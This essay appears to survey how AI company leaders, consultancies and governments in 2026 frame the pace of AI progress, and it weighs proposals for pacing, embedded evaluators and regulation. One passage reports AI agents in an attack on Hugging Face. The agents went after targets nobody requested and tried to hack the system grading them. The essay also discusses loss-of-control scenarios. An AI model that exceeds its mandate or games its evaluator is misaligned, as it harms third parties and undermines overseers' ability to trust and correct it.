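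He also explained why Anthropic had previously asked for so little regulation. People who extrapolated the trend expected AI to reshape every area of policy, while people who looked at what it could do at the time saw something like a new consumer app. Few policymakers were willing to act, and nobody knew exactly what to regulate, so Anthropic supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results.

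The June essay goes further and proposes regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test the largest AI models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model's release, or reverse it, if the risk was too high. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly. If AI later came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, governments might need harsher measures, but Amodei did not want to "get ahead of ourselves".

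Three months later, Amodei was asking for a slowdown. The change is consistent with his rule of waiting for evidence, but it also shows a problem with that rule. Congress can take several years to act. If the length of the tasks AI can finish doubles every four months, it will grow 64-fold during the two years a law might take to pass. In June, Amodei worried that governments were already at least a year behind. Smooth progress gives governments plenty of warning in theory, but if they respond only to dangers they have already seen, they will always be regulating an earlier generation of AI.

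He gave two reasons for the September proposal. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, which partly supports this, but METR compared whole years, so its finding can't show whether the pace changed in the summer.

The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Amodei described a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with equally bad values could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Like Pachocki's case for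 slowing down, this argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capabilities.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models of the time couldn't deceive anyone effectively or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models have the problems that researchers need to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

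His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that an employee has. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. Regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
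2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides comply.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately. It had already made temporary changes to its pace of development, and when it announced them, it mentioned that some of its leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for coordinated pacing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. Embedded evaluators would help with verification but can't make a company's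 decisions predictable.

### Five principles and a six-week delay

The November essay outlines a law to make much of this mandatory. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, discusses its five principles for the AI Futures Project:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using it internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
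2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test all frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to provide the access that Anthropic volunteered.
4. **A speed limit.** When a company develops a significantly more capable model, it waits before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it.
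5. **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research.

In June, Amodei wanted governments to have the power to block a model's release. He now wants that power to also cover internal training and use, where recursive self-improvement would happen.

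The speed limit is an attempt to regulate a gradual process. Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used AI to filter data and make their chips run more efficiently. At the other extreme, AI could build its own successors while no human intervenes or understands what is happening. Self-improvement has no obvious starting point between the two. With a waiting period, regulators don't have to find one, because the wait limits how fast AI can improve itself, however much of the work AI does.

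Anthropic is trying a shorter version. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to research new capabilities. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

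Lifland's group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because the delay postpones only one training run while the rest of Anthropic's research continues. A waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the feedback loop again with every new model. The group estimates that a 14-day wait, if it lasted throughout takeoff, would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and those for the 60-to-90-day wait also rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and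 covers every small improvement.

So the delay could be expensive for Anthropic and still give the world very little extra time. Its next product may reach customers six weeks later, while work on subsequent systems barely slows.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle.

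Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop developing it if the company no longer believed it could be made safe.

Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. His group agrees with Amodei that AI is accelerating, but is much less confident that researchers can solve alignment quickly. The United States might be able to slow down on its own and stay ahead of China if alignment needs only an extra year or two, but Lifland thinks it will take many years, longer than any American lead, so China has to slow down too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't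 really argue for his claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The complaint is fair, because most of the case against a pause depends on that claim.

### Google DeepMind: "foothills of the singularity"

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory now called Google DeepMind, has described the present as the "foothills of the singularity". Altman's event horizon is a line that people have already crossed without noticing, whereas foothills come before the steep part of a climb. Hassabis's metaphor implies that change is gradual now and serves as a warning about what comes next.

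For a long time, Hassabis put AGI at least five to ten years away. According to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), he shortened this to three to five years in early 2026 and to two or three in an interview with The Wall Street Journal that October. His definition of AGI is demanding. In February he proposed an "Einstein test", in which an AI system learns only what scientists knew before 1901 and then has to work out, without hints, the theories that Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Someone with a looser definition could conclude from the same systems that AGI has already arrived.

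Hassabis's position on safety measures is less clear. At Davos in January 2026, he said that a somewhat slower pace would help society get AI right but would require coordination. In July he saw a "precious window before AGI arrives", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. In the October interview he was unenthusiastic about the bills governments were preparing. He thought that regulating something people don't yet understand would almost certainly produce the wrong rules, which would do more harm than having none. Then on 1 December he backed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called AI regulation and governance very important, according to IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

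He could consistently believe all of this if he wants international coordination and thinks the current bills are bad. But a government would probably wait if it followed his October advice, though not if it followed his July advice.

Hassabis's October argument is nearly the same as the one Amodei gave in June for Anthropic's earlier caution, which was that nobody knew what form the risks would take, so rules written in advance might have missed them. Both think regulators need to understand a danger before they write detailed rules about it. Amodei believes they now understand cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control well enough to require tests, but Hassabis was not convinced. The argument for waiting gets weaker as AGI gets closer, though, because a law can take about two or three years to pass.

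Hassabis and Amodei also disagree about why people fear AI. Hassabis thinks the debate is stuck between utopia and the end of the world, and that people will lose their fear when AI cures serious diseases. Amodei wrote in June that people worry about AI "because they correctly perceive that its risks are real", and he rejects the idea that AI has a marketing problem. If he is right, such cures would make people more grateful for AI but not much less worried about losing control of it.

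### Meta: "The Future is for Everyone" and "Superintelligence is Arriving"

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also expects superintelligence soon. In August 2026, he wrote in *The Future is for Everyone* that people would be able to use it "in the next few years". He places it among the most important technologies in history and expects its opportunities and challenges to be greater than any in living memory.

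But he presents this huge change as a continuation of earlier ones. He says people have feared being left behind by every transformative technology, and each time more of them ended up prosperous, healthy and free. He expects AI to increase employment over time. His examples are also everyday ones, such as an AI agent that plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends and orders the ingredients. Like Altman's, his historical argument doesn't account for the possibility that AI will be able to do the new jobs too.

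Zuckerberg is surprised that many AI developers talk so much of "doom", and doesn't understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He stresses the danger that a few institutions will control superintelligence, and proposes giving it to everyone, with "balance of power as the foundation of safety".

Meta is therefore publishing the weights of some of its models, so that anyone can run them. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that the company's independent board will have the power to approve safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. Zuckerberg also said government policy would be necessary, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

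Recursive self-improvement is a problem for this plan because the first company to achieve it might leave everyone else behind. According to *Zuckerberg's Superintelligence Memo*, Zuckerberg's answer is that several companies need to achieve it at about the same time, and that people must direct most of the world's AI towards their own goals. The critique objects that nobody controls the timing. Pacing could help keep the companies level, but it would also require the kind of central coordination that Zuckerberg distrusts.

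Three months later, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded much more worried. On 22 November, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, Wang posted an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, quotes him as writing that AI models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". Wang sees the remaining obstacles as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Narayanan and Kapoor also think the main obstacles lie outside the models, but they expect these obstacles to slow change for decades, while Wang thinks what people do over the next year will matter a great deal.

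He found it hard to imagine humanity controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes him as saying the same about AI "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He also accused his own industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable and asking only how to build it safely.

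The post got more than 8 million views in half a day. Lichtenberg reports that Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former speechwriter, wanted elected officials to do everything they could to stop the companies from handing control to machines, and that the conservative commentator Megyn Kelly demanded an "all-hands-on-deck reaction". Two commentators' reactions are poor evidence of how the public responded. Wang's post also combined a near date, a loss of control and a comparison with the atomic bomb, so we can't tell which of them caused the alarm.

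After the backlash, Wang stressed that "this path is not inevitable". He pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months, and to Zuckerberg's view that most computing power should serve customers rather than self-improving AI. Meta can reverse these choices, and it still expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion this year, largely on AI infrastructure.

### Who controls AI, and whether anyone can

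Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Zuckerberg is about whether to worry more about the people who own AI or about the AI itself. Spreading AI widely makes sense if the main danger is that one company or government gains too much power, and licences and limits could make that danger worse by protecting the companies already in the lead. But if the main danger is that AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them, spreading them widely means that more people are running systems they can't control, and a company can't recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

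Amodei wrote in June that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and that each needs checks on its power. But a balance of power does little to address an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where the agents used methods that nobody had approved, because giving everyone such agents would not make them more obedient.

The companies' commercial interests align with their arguments. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Fortune (2026) that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI designed by Meta. Anthropic would lose less from a slowdown that also applied to its competitors than from slowing down alone.

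Zuckerberg has asked why people who fear AI rush to build it. In November, Amodei answered with the "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts safer practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing towards both better safety practices and superintelligence, and that even the best practices available are far from adequate.

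## How consultancies and governments describe AI progress

The heads of AI companies mostly argue about what to do with a technology they expect to be enormously powerful. Consultancies and governments have to tell insurers or health ministries what to do next year, so many of their documents begin by describing AI as revolutionary and then set out a plan for ordinary adoption.

### Consultancies: transformation through workflows

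McKinsey has surveyed companies about AI for nearly a decade. Its report *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) describes generative AI as the start of "a new era", but finds that most organisations had not built it into their work deeply enough to gain much from it.

In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. Among organisations using AI, 44% were deploying it at scale, up from 38% a year earlier. Eight in ten respondents thought AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same share as the year before.

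The McKinsey team says this is because most companies add AI to their old workflows when they should redesign them. About 6% of respondents were "high performers", who attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. Tara Balakrishnan, a co-author, writes that the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change".

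McKinsey describes a large change in gradualist terms. It expects AI to transform businesses as they move from experiments to pilots to wider use, at a speed that depends mostly on managers. Its survey contains no forecast of what AI models will be able to do, so all of its numbers are compatible with the view that AI will take over AI research in 2027.

The advice also rests on thin evidence. The survey included only 92 high performers, classified by their own estimates of profit. Because it was taken at one moment, it can't show whether redesigning workflows made these companies profitable or profitable companies had more money and patience to redesign workflows.

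The figures on jobs are better evidence that organisations change slowly. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had, and the 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern. The share expecting a reduction in the next year still rose to 39%. But the 2026 survey closed in early June, just before the summer when, according to Amodei, AI progress became drastically faster.

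Consultancies' economic forecasts can also sound more dramatic than they are. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by economists who advise the US president, lists several. PwC estimates that AI will raise world output by 1% to 15% over ten years. Even 15% amounts to about 1.4% of extra growth a year, which would make the world a lot richer, though no single year would feel like a break. McKinsey's 2023 estimate for generative AI is 2.4% to 4.1% in the long run.

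### Why a large but manageable change suits a consultancy

McKinsey sells help with the kind of redesign it recommends, so it benefits most from forecasting change that is large enough to worry executives but slow enough for them to manage. A client who expected AI to change very little wouldn't need this help, and one who expected people to lose control of AI in 2027 would see little point in a three-year transformation plan.

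Other consultancies have similar incentives. Boston Consulting Group tells clients to put 10% of their effort into algorithms, 20% into technology and data, and 70% into people and processes, where consultants can sell a lot of help. Gartner is best known for its "hype cycle", a chart on which each new technology rises to a peak of inflated expectations, falls into a trough of disillusionment and then climbs to a "plateau of productivity". The chart does not allow for a technology that keeps accelerating because it improves itself.

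Consultancies' incentive to sell implementation services doesn't make their description wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't sell such services, also expect organisations to adapt slowly. Flat profits are awkward for a company that has spent years advising clients on AI, but they also give those clients a reason to buy more advice. Executives who read these reports are usually planning next year's budget, so a report on adoption is more useful to them than one on superintelligence.

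McKinsey's account of safety likewise covers what a company can do about its own AI, such as deciding when a person must check a model's output or preventing an AI agent from taking unauthorised actions. These are sensible measures for a bank using a chatbot, but they don't address what happens in the laboratory that trains the model.

### The United States: three revolutions and a bottleneck

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the potential of AI as "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once". It also identifies "limited and slow adoption" as the bottleneck, especially in large organisations and in sectors such as healthcare. The plan proposes to overcome this delay with a "try-first" culture and fewer regulations.

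The Trump administration's AI plan gives no date for AGI. A commentator in Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) criticised it for not addressing AGI or superintelligence at all. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that the plan concentrated on near-term actions, but did not necessarily treat this as a flaw, because the plan drew on more than 10,000 public responses.

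The White House acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and it wants to fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems. It also wants government experts to work with developers to test the most advanced models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The firmest safety rule applies to biologists rather than AI developers. Institutions with federal research funding would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers, and the government would enforce this.

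The White House talks of three simultaneous revolutions but shows less caution than that might suggest, because it presents AI as a race for global dominance. If the prize is enormous and a rival might take it, a bigger expected change is a reason to go faster. The same forecast that leads Amodei to ask for limits on the speed of AI development can therefore lead a government to remove them.

The Council of Economic Advisers uses both framings. It compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and writes that "the incredible speed of change cannot be overstated", with many measures of AI doubling every few months. But it also says that productivity gains come late, since much of the growth of the 1990s came from investments in technology during the 1970s and 1980s.

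Its economists leave AGI mostly outside their analysis because, they say, AI able to do every human task would produce explosive growth and a very different world. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google are all trying to build AGI or superintelligence. The paper's main estimates therefore assume that these companies will not fully succeed within the period it covers, or at least that economists can study AGI separately.

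The table of estimates makes this gap easy to miss. One study in it predicts that AI will raise US output by 20% to 45% over ten years. The row below gives "≥45%" for a 2001 paper by Robin Hanson on machines that can do all human work. The two figures look similar, but Hanson's is a growth rate per year, according to a note under the table. An economy that grows by 45% every year is about 41 times as large after ten years, rather than 45% larger.

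### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

In September 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced "The Era of Super Intelligence" and an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Renaming existing technology involves no new forecast, so the change is closer to pure framing than most of what companies and governments publish about AI.

The government used the new term to celebrate AI, although many people associate it with losing control of the technology. It presented the term alongside an agreement with AI companies, without a stricter policy. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with these companies instead of regulating them.

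The administration had shown some caution earlier, under the old name. In August, it finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, though CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it did not publish the framework. The order behind the framework asks companies to let the government preview powerful models before their public release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, writes that the president's new "super intelligence" task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

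### China, the European Union and Britain

China's "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council published in August 2025, is a clear example of a government presenting a very large change as a schedule. The policy calls for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for China to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. It measures progress by how widely people use AI and sets no milestone for how capable AI becomes. It also calls for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency responses, and names problems such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and biased algorithms.

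The European Commission's "Apply AI" strategy, from October 2025, is also mostly about adoption. It encourages companies and public bodies to consider AI whenever they have a problem to solve. But the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. So a government can describe AI as something for industry to adopt step by step and still impose binding rules on the companies that build it.

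In 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science described five scenarios for AI in 2030, including "AI Disappoints" and "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge". Scenarios let a government prepare for a sudden change without predicting one. The largest international assessment of AI also uses them.

### Four futures in the *International AI Safety Report*

More than 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries:

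| Progress | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Does hours of work quickly, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Slows | A useful assistant | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | An expert collaborator that can often do a month of professional work | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years |
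| Accelerates | A remote worker who matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The experts considered all four scenarios plausible but agreed little on which was most likely. Even in the fastest one, AI continues to improve exponentially, with new algorithms and AI's own contributions to AI research adding to the gains. That scenario ends at roughly human ability, about where a takeoff would begin, so the four scenarios leave out the future that most worries Pachocki and Amodei.

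The report does cover sudden changes in particular abilities, which can appear abruptly while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are. If the ability to plan a cyberattack appeared suddenly, steady average improvement would do little to reassure the people defending a power grid.

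The experts also cite a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. Six years in two is three times the earlier pace. In November, the AI Futures Project estimated 1.7 times using a different measure of progress, but its estimate makes the faster scenarios look more likely than they did in February.

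Policymakers therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", the same choice between regulating too early and too late that divides Hassabis and Amodei. The choice is harder because adoption speeds differ between fields, so a rule timed for one could be badly timed for another. Software developers took up AI coding assistants within one to four years, while medical AI that performs well in research often needs another three to five years to reach ordinary clinics.

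The experts recommend preparing for several scenarios, using several layers of safeguards and watching for signs of faster progress. They do not endorse particular laws, and *International AI safety report 2026*, from Australia's Department of Industry, notes that the assessment makes no specific policy recommendations. This is probably why so many countries could support the assessment. It also allows a government to cite the assessment in favour of a pause on training or of no new law at all.

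### The Dallas Fed's chart

One chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas shows both framings together. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, plotted US output per person since 1870, which has grown by about 1.9% a year through two world wars and the arrival of electricity and computers. They then drew four lines to 2050:

- Growth continues at its historical rate.
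- AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years.
- In a "benign" singularity, machines learn to produce everything, and output shoots upwards.
- In the other singularity, machines wipe out humanity, and output falls to zero.

Wynne and Derr's June 2025 abstract for the Dallas Fed also describes both possibilities, a continuation of "longstanding productivity gains" or a drastic change "in relatively short order". They saw little empirical evidence for either extreme and thought the 0.3-point scenario more reasonable. They state that their views are not the bank's.

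The chart spread without most of these qualifications. The headline of Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* lists human extinction and infinite wealth before faster productivity growth. The political scientist Sean Richey objected to the chart itself, pointing out in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that its two singularity lines appear beside 150 years of real data but are not based on any model or regression.

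Richey's criticism is fair, though Wynne and Derr labeled the lines as hypothetical. The chart's other weakness is the large gap between its ordinary and extraordinary futures. The 0.3 points are the lowest estimate in a Goldman Sachs range that runs up to 3.0, with a median of 1.5. If productivity gains pass fully into output per person, an extra 0.3 points for ten years makes Americans about 3% richer in 2050 than the historical trend would. An extra 1.5 points makes them about 16% richer, and 3 points about 34%. Because the chart shows only the lowest estimate, its gradual future looks almost identical to no change, and the only big changes it shows are the end of scarcity and human extinction.

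A more recent set of scenarios fills some of this gap. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, built a model that turns assumptions about AI's abilities into effects on growth, wages and unemployment. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year. A "substantial" scenario falls between the two. Readers can dispute the model's assumptions, which they can't do with a hand-drawn line. But Anthropic has an interest in how people see AI's economic effects, and its model covers neither the end of scarcity nor extinction.

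### Comparing the documents

| Document | Shape | Speed | Size | Date | Measures proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues, August 2026 | Experiments, pilots, then wide use | Whatever organisations can absorb | Transformed businesses | The next one to three years | Human checks and risk management inside companies |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | A revolution that slow adoption is holding back | A race | Three revolutions at once | None | Deregulation, safety research, testing with developers |
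| Council of Economic Advisers, January 2026 | Exponential trends, delayed gains | Doubling every few months | About 1% to 45% of output, leaving out AGI | Mostly ten years | Investment and deregulation |
| China's "AI Plus", August 2025 | Steadily wider use | Set by official targets | A new stage of economy and society | 2027, 2030 and 2035 | Monitoring, warnings, emergency responses |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Four possible paths | From a standstill to faster than today | From unreliable tools to human-level workers | 2030 | Preparation for several scenarios |
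| Wynne and Derr, June 2025 | A steady line or a vertical break | 0.3 extra points a year, or explosive | A few thousand dollars each, limitless wealth or extinction | 2050 | None |

This comparison uses a few prominent documents as examples. It can't show how common each framing is, or whether either one makes readers more willing to support safety measures. To measure how common the framings are, researchers would need to do a systematic content analysis, collecting a defined set of texts and classifying each one by the same rules.

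Some studies classify what governments and companies write about AI, but not by how they describe the pace of progress. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena coded the principles in 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from companies, governments and other organisations. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 of them. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach came closer to the question of pace in 2022 with an interpretive study of the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that governments presented AI as inevitable and massively disruptive, which describes the size of the change more than whether it is gradual or sudden. Archivists also sort policies by theme. AGORA's entry for the *2025 AI Action Plan*, for example, lists subjects such as cybersecurity, workforce retraining and biosecurity.

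None of these separates gradual from sudden progress. Doing so would require coding shape, speed, size and date separately, and probably coding different parts of the same document separately. For example, on a single scale, the AI Action Plan would count as sudden on page 1 and gradual by page 5.

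## Do companies say in public what they expect in private?

Documents like the AI Action Plan show what an organisation chose to publish, but not what its leaders believe. The difference matters a great deal for AI companies, because governments and the public get much of their information about unreleased systems from the companies themselves.

A company could mislead people in two directions. It could exaggerate how fast AI will improve to raise money, win customers and attract researchers who want to work on something historic. Its private forecasts would then predict slower progress than its public ones, and it would avoid spending money that only pays off if the public forecast comes true. Or it could play down the change to avoid regulation, lawsuits and public anger. Its internal documents would then be more alarming than its testimony, and its lobbyists would oppose rules that seem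 necessary if its own forecasts are right. A company could also do both, promising investors a revolution while telling legislators that existing law is enough.

Outsiders can't observe what executives privately expect, but they can judge each piece of evidence by what someone would have to risk or spend to fake it. Executives risk almost nothing by misstating their expectations in an essay or a podcast interview. Survey respondents can also lie easily, though most gain little by it. A false statement in a securities filing or under oath can lead to a lawsuit or a prosecution. Committing hundreds of billions of dollars to a forecast is expensive whether or not anyone believes the forecast.

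### What AI company employees expect for the economy

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked everyone to give odds for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
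- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and finishes years of research in months or days.

On average, economists gave these scenarios 39%, 47% and 14%, and the public gave them 41%, 41% and 18%. Superforecasters were the most sceptical, with 45% for the slow scenario and 13% for the rapid one. Karger and colleagues usually pool the company employees with the policy researchers as "AI experts". This group also thought the rapid scenario the least likely, but its members disagreed widely, and the middle half gave the slow scenario between 16.5% and 60%.

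These percentages are the odds that each scenario will be the closest match of the three, so 14% for the rapid scenario does not mean a 14% chance that everything in its description comes true. Such answers are easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports experts' average odds from a related survey as 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, and one reader objected that this summary seriously misreported the answers.

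Although most respondents expected large advances, the median forecast for US economic growth up to 2030 was 2.4% to 2.5% a year in every group. The groups differed more about the 2040s, especially if AI progress turned out to be rapid:

| Group | Respondents | Growth a year, 2045–2049 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5–3.0% | 4.0% |
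| AI experts | 52 (27 from companies) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| General public | 401 | 2.5–3.0% | 4.5% |

A forecast of 2.5% growth is higher than most official and private forecasts for the same years, which are around 2%, but it is far from a forecast of another industrial revolution. This is partly because the scenarios describe what AI can do, and Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms and technical problems could delay its use. Economists who forecast near-normal growth mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population and infrastructure shortages, and pointed out that earlier general-purpose technologies also took a long time to affect the economy.

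The median economist expected growth of 3.3% a year in the late 2020s even if AI progress was rapid. If that scenario has a 14% chance and the overall forecast is 2.5%, growth in the other two scenarios has to average about 2.4%. The possibility of AI that surpasses people at most tasks therefore adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the forecast. Medians don't show the most extreme forecasts, though, and some of the AI experts forecast growth well above 10% in the rapid scenario.

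This is limited evidence that AI executives exaggerate. Dario Amodei has said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, while the typical respondent expected roughly normal growth and only small declines in the share of people working or looking for work. But the survey included only 27 employees, who came from companies that build or apply advanced AI, including start-ups. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds, and about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, so the busiest researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic probably did not take part. The survey also closed months before the summer when, according to Amodei, progress sped up.

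### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

A much larger survey suggests the opposite. In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 US adults, asking both groups mostly the same questions (Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the employees and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

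The two groups had similar views about what AI can do today. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The employees differed from the public in how much they expected AI to improve and in how much it already helped them. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of the employees and 26% of the public said that a task well suited to AI took them a quarter of the usual time or less.

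Anthropic's researchers also used an economic model to calculate the growth in 2030 that the answers implied. According to a Korean summary of their paper, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the median was 17.1% for employees and 5.4% for the public. The employees' median is higher than the 15% growth in the scenario that Jones, Sacher and colleagues called "extreme", which is the most dramatic of the company's published scenarios.

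But Anthropic's model calculated the 17.1% figure from employees' answers to questions about tasks and time, and no employee forecast it directly. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly for a growth forecast, the median was about 2.5%, less than half of what Anthropic's model calculated from the public's answers. The two surveys used different samples at different times, but some of the gap probably comes from the model, because people thinking about their own tasks may forget delays they would consider when thinking about the whole economy.

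The 1,334 employees who responded are about 27% of a workforce of 5,000, and Anthropic had slightly more than 5,000 employees by November. People who are excited about AI may have been more likely to respond. If only half of the other employees expected a Nobel-level discovery, the figure for the whole company would be about 61%, still far above the public's. So the difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

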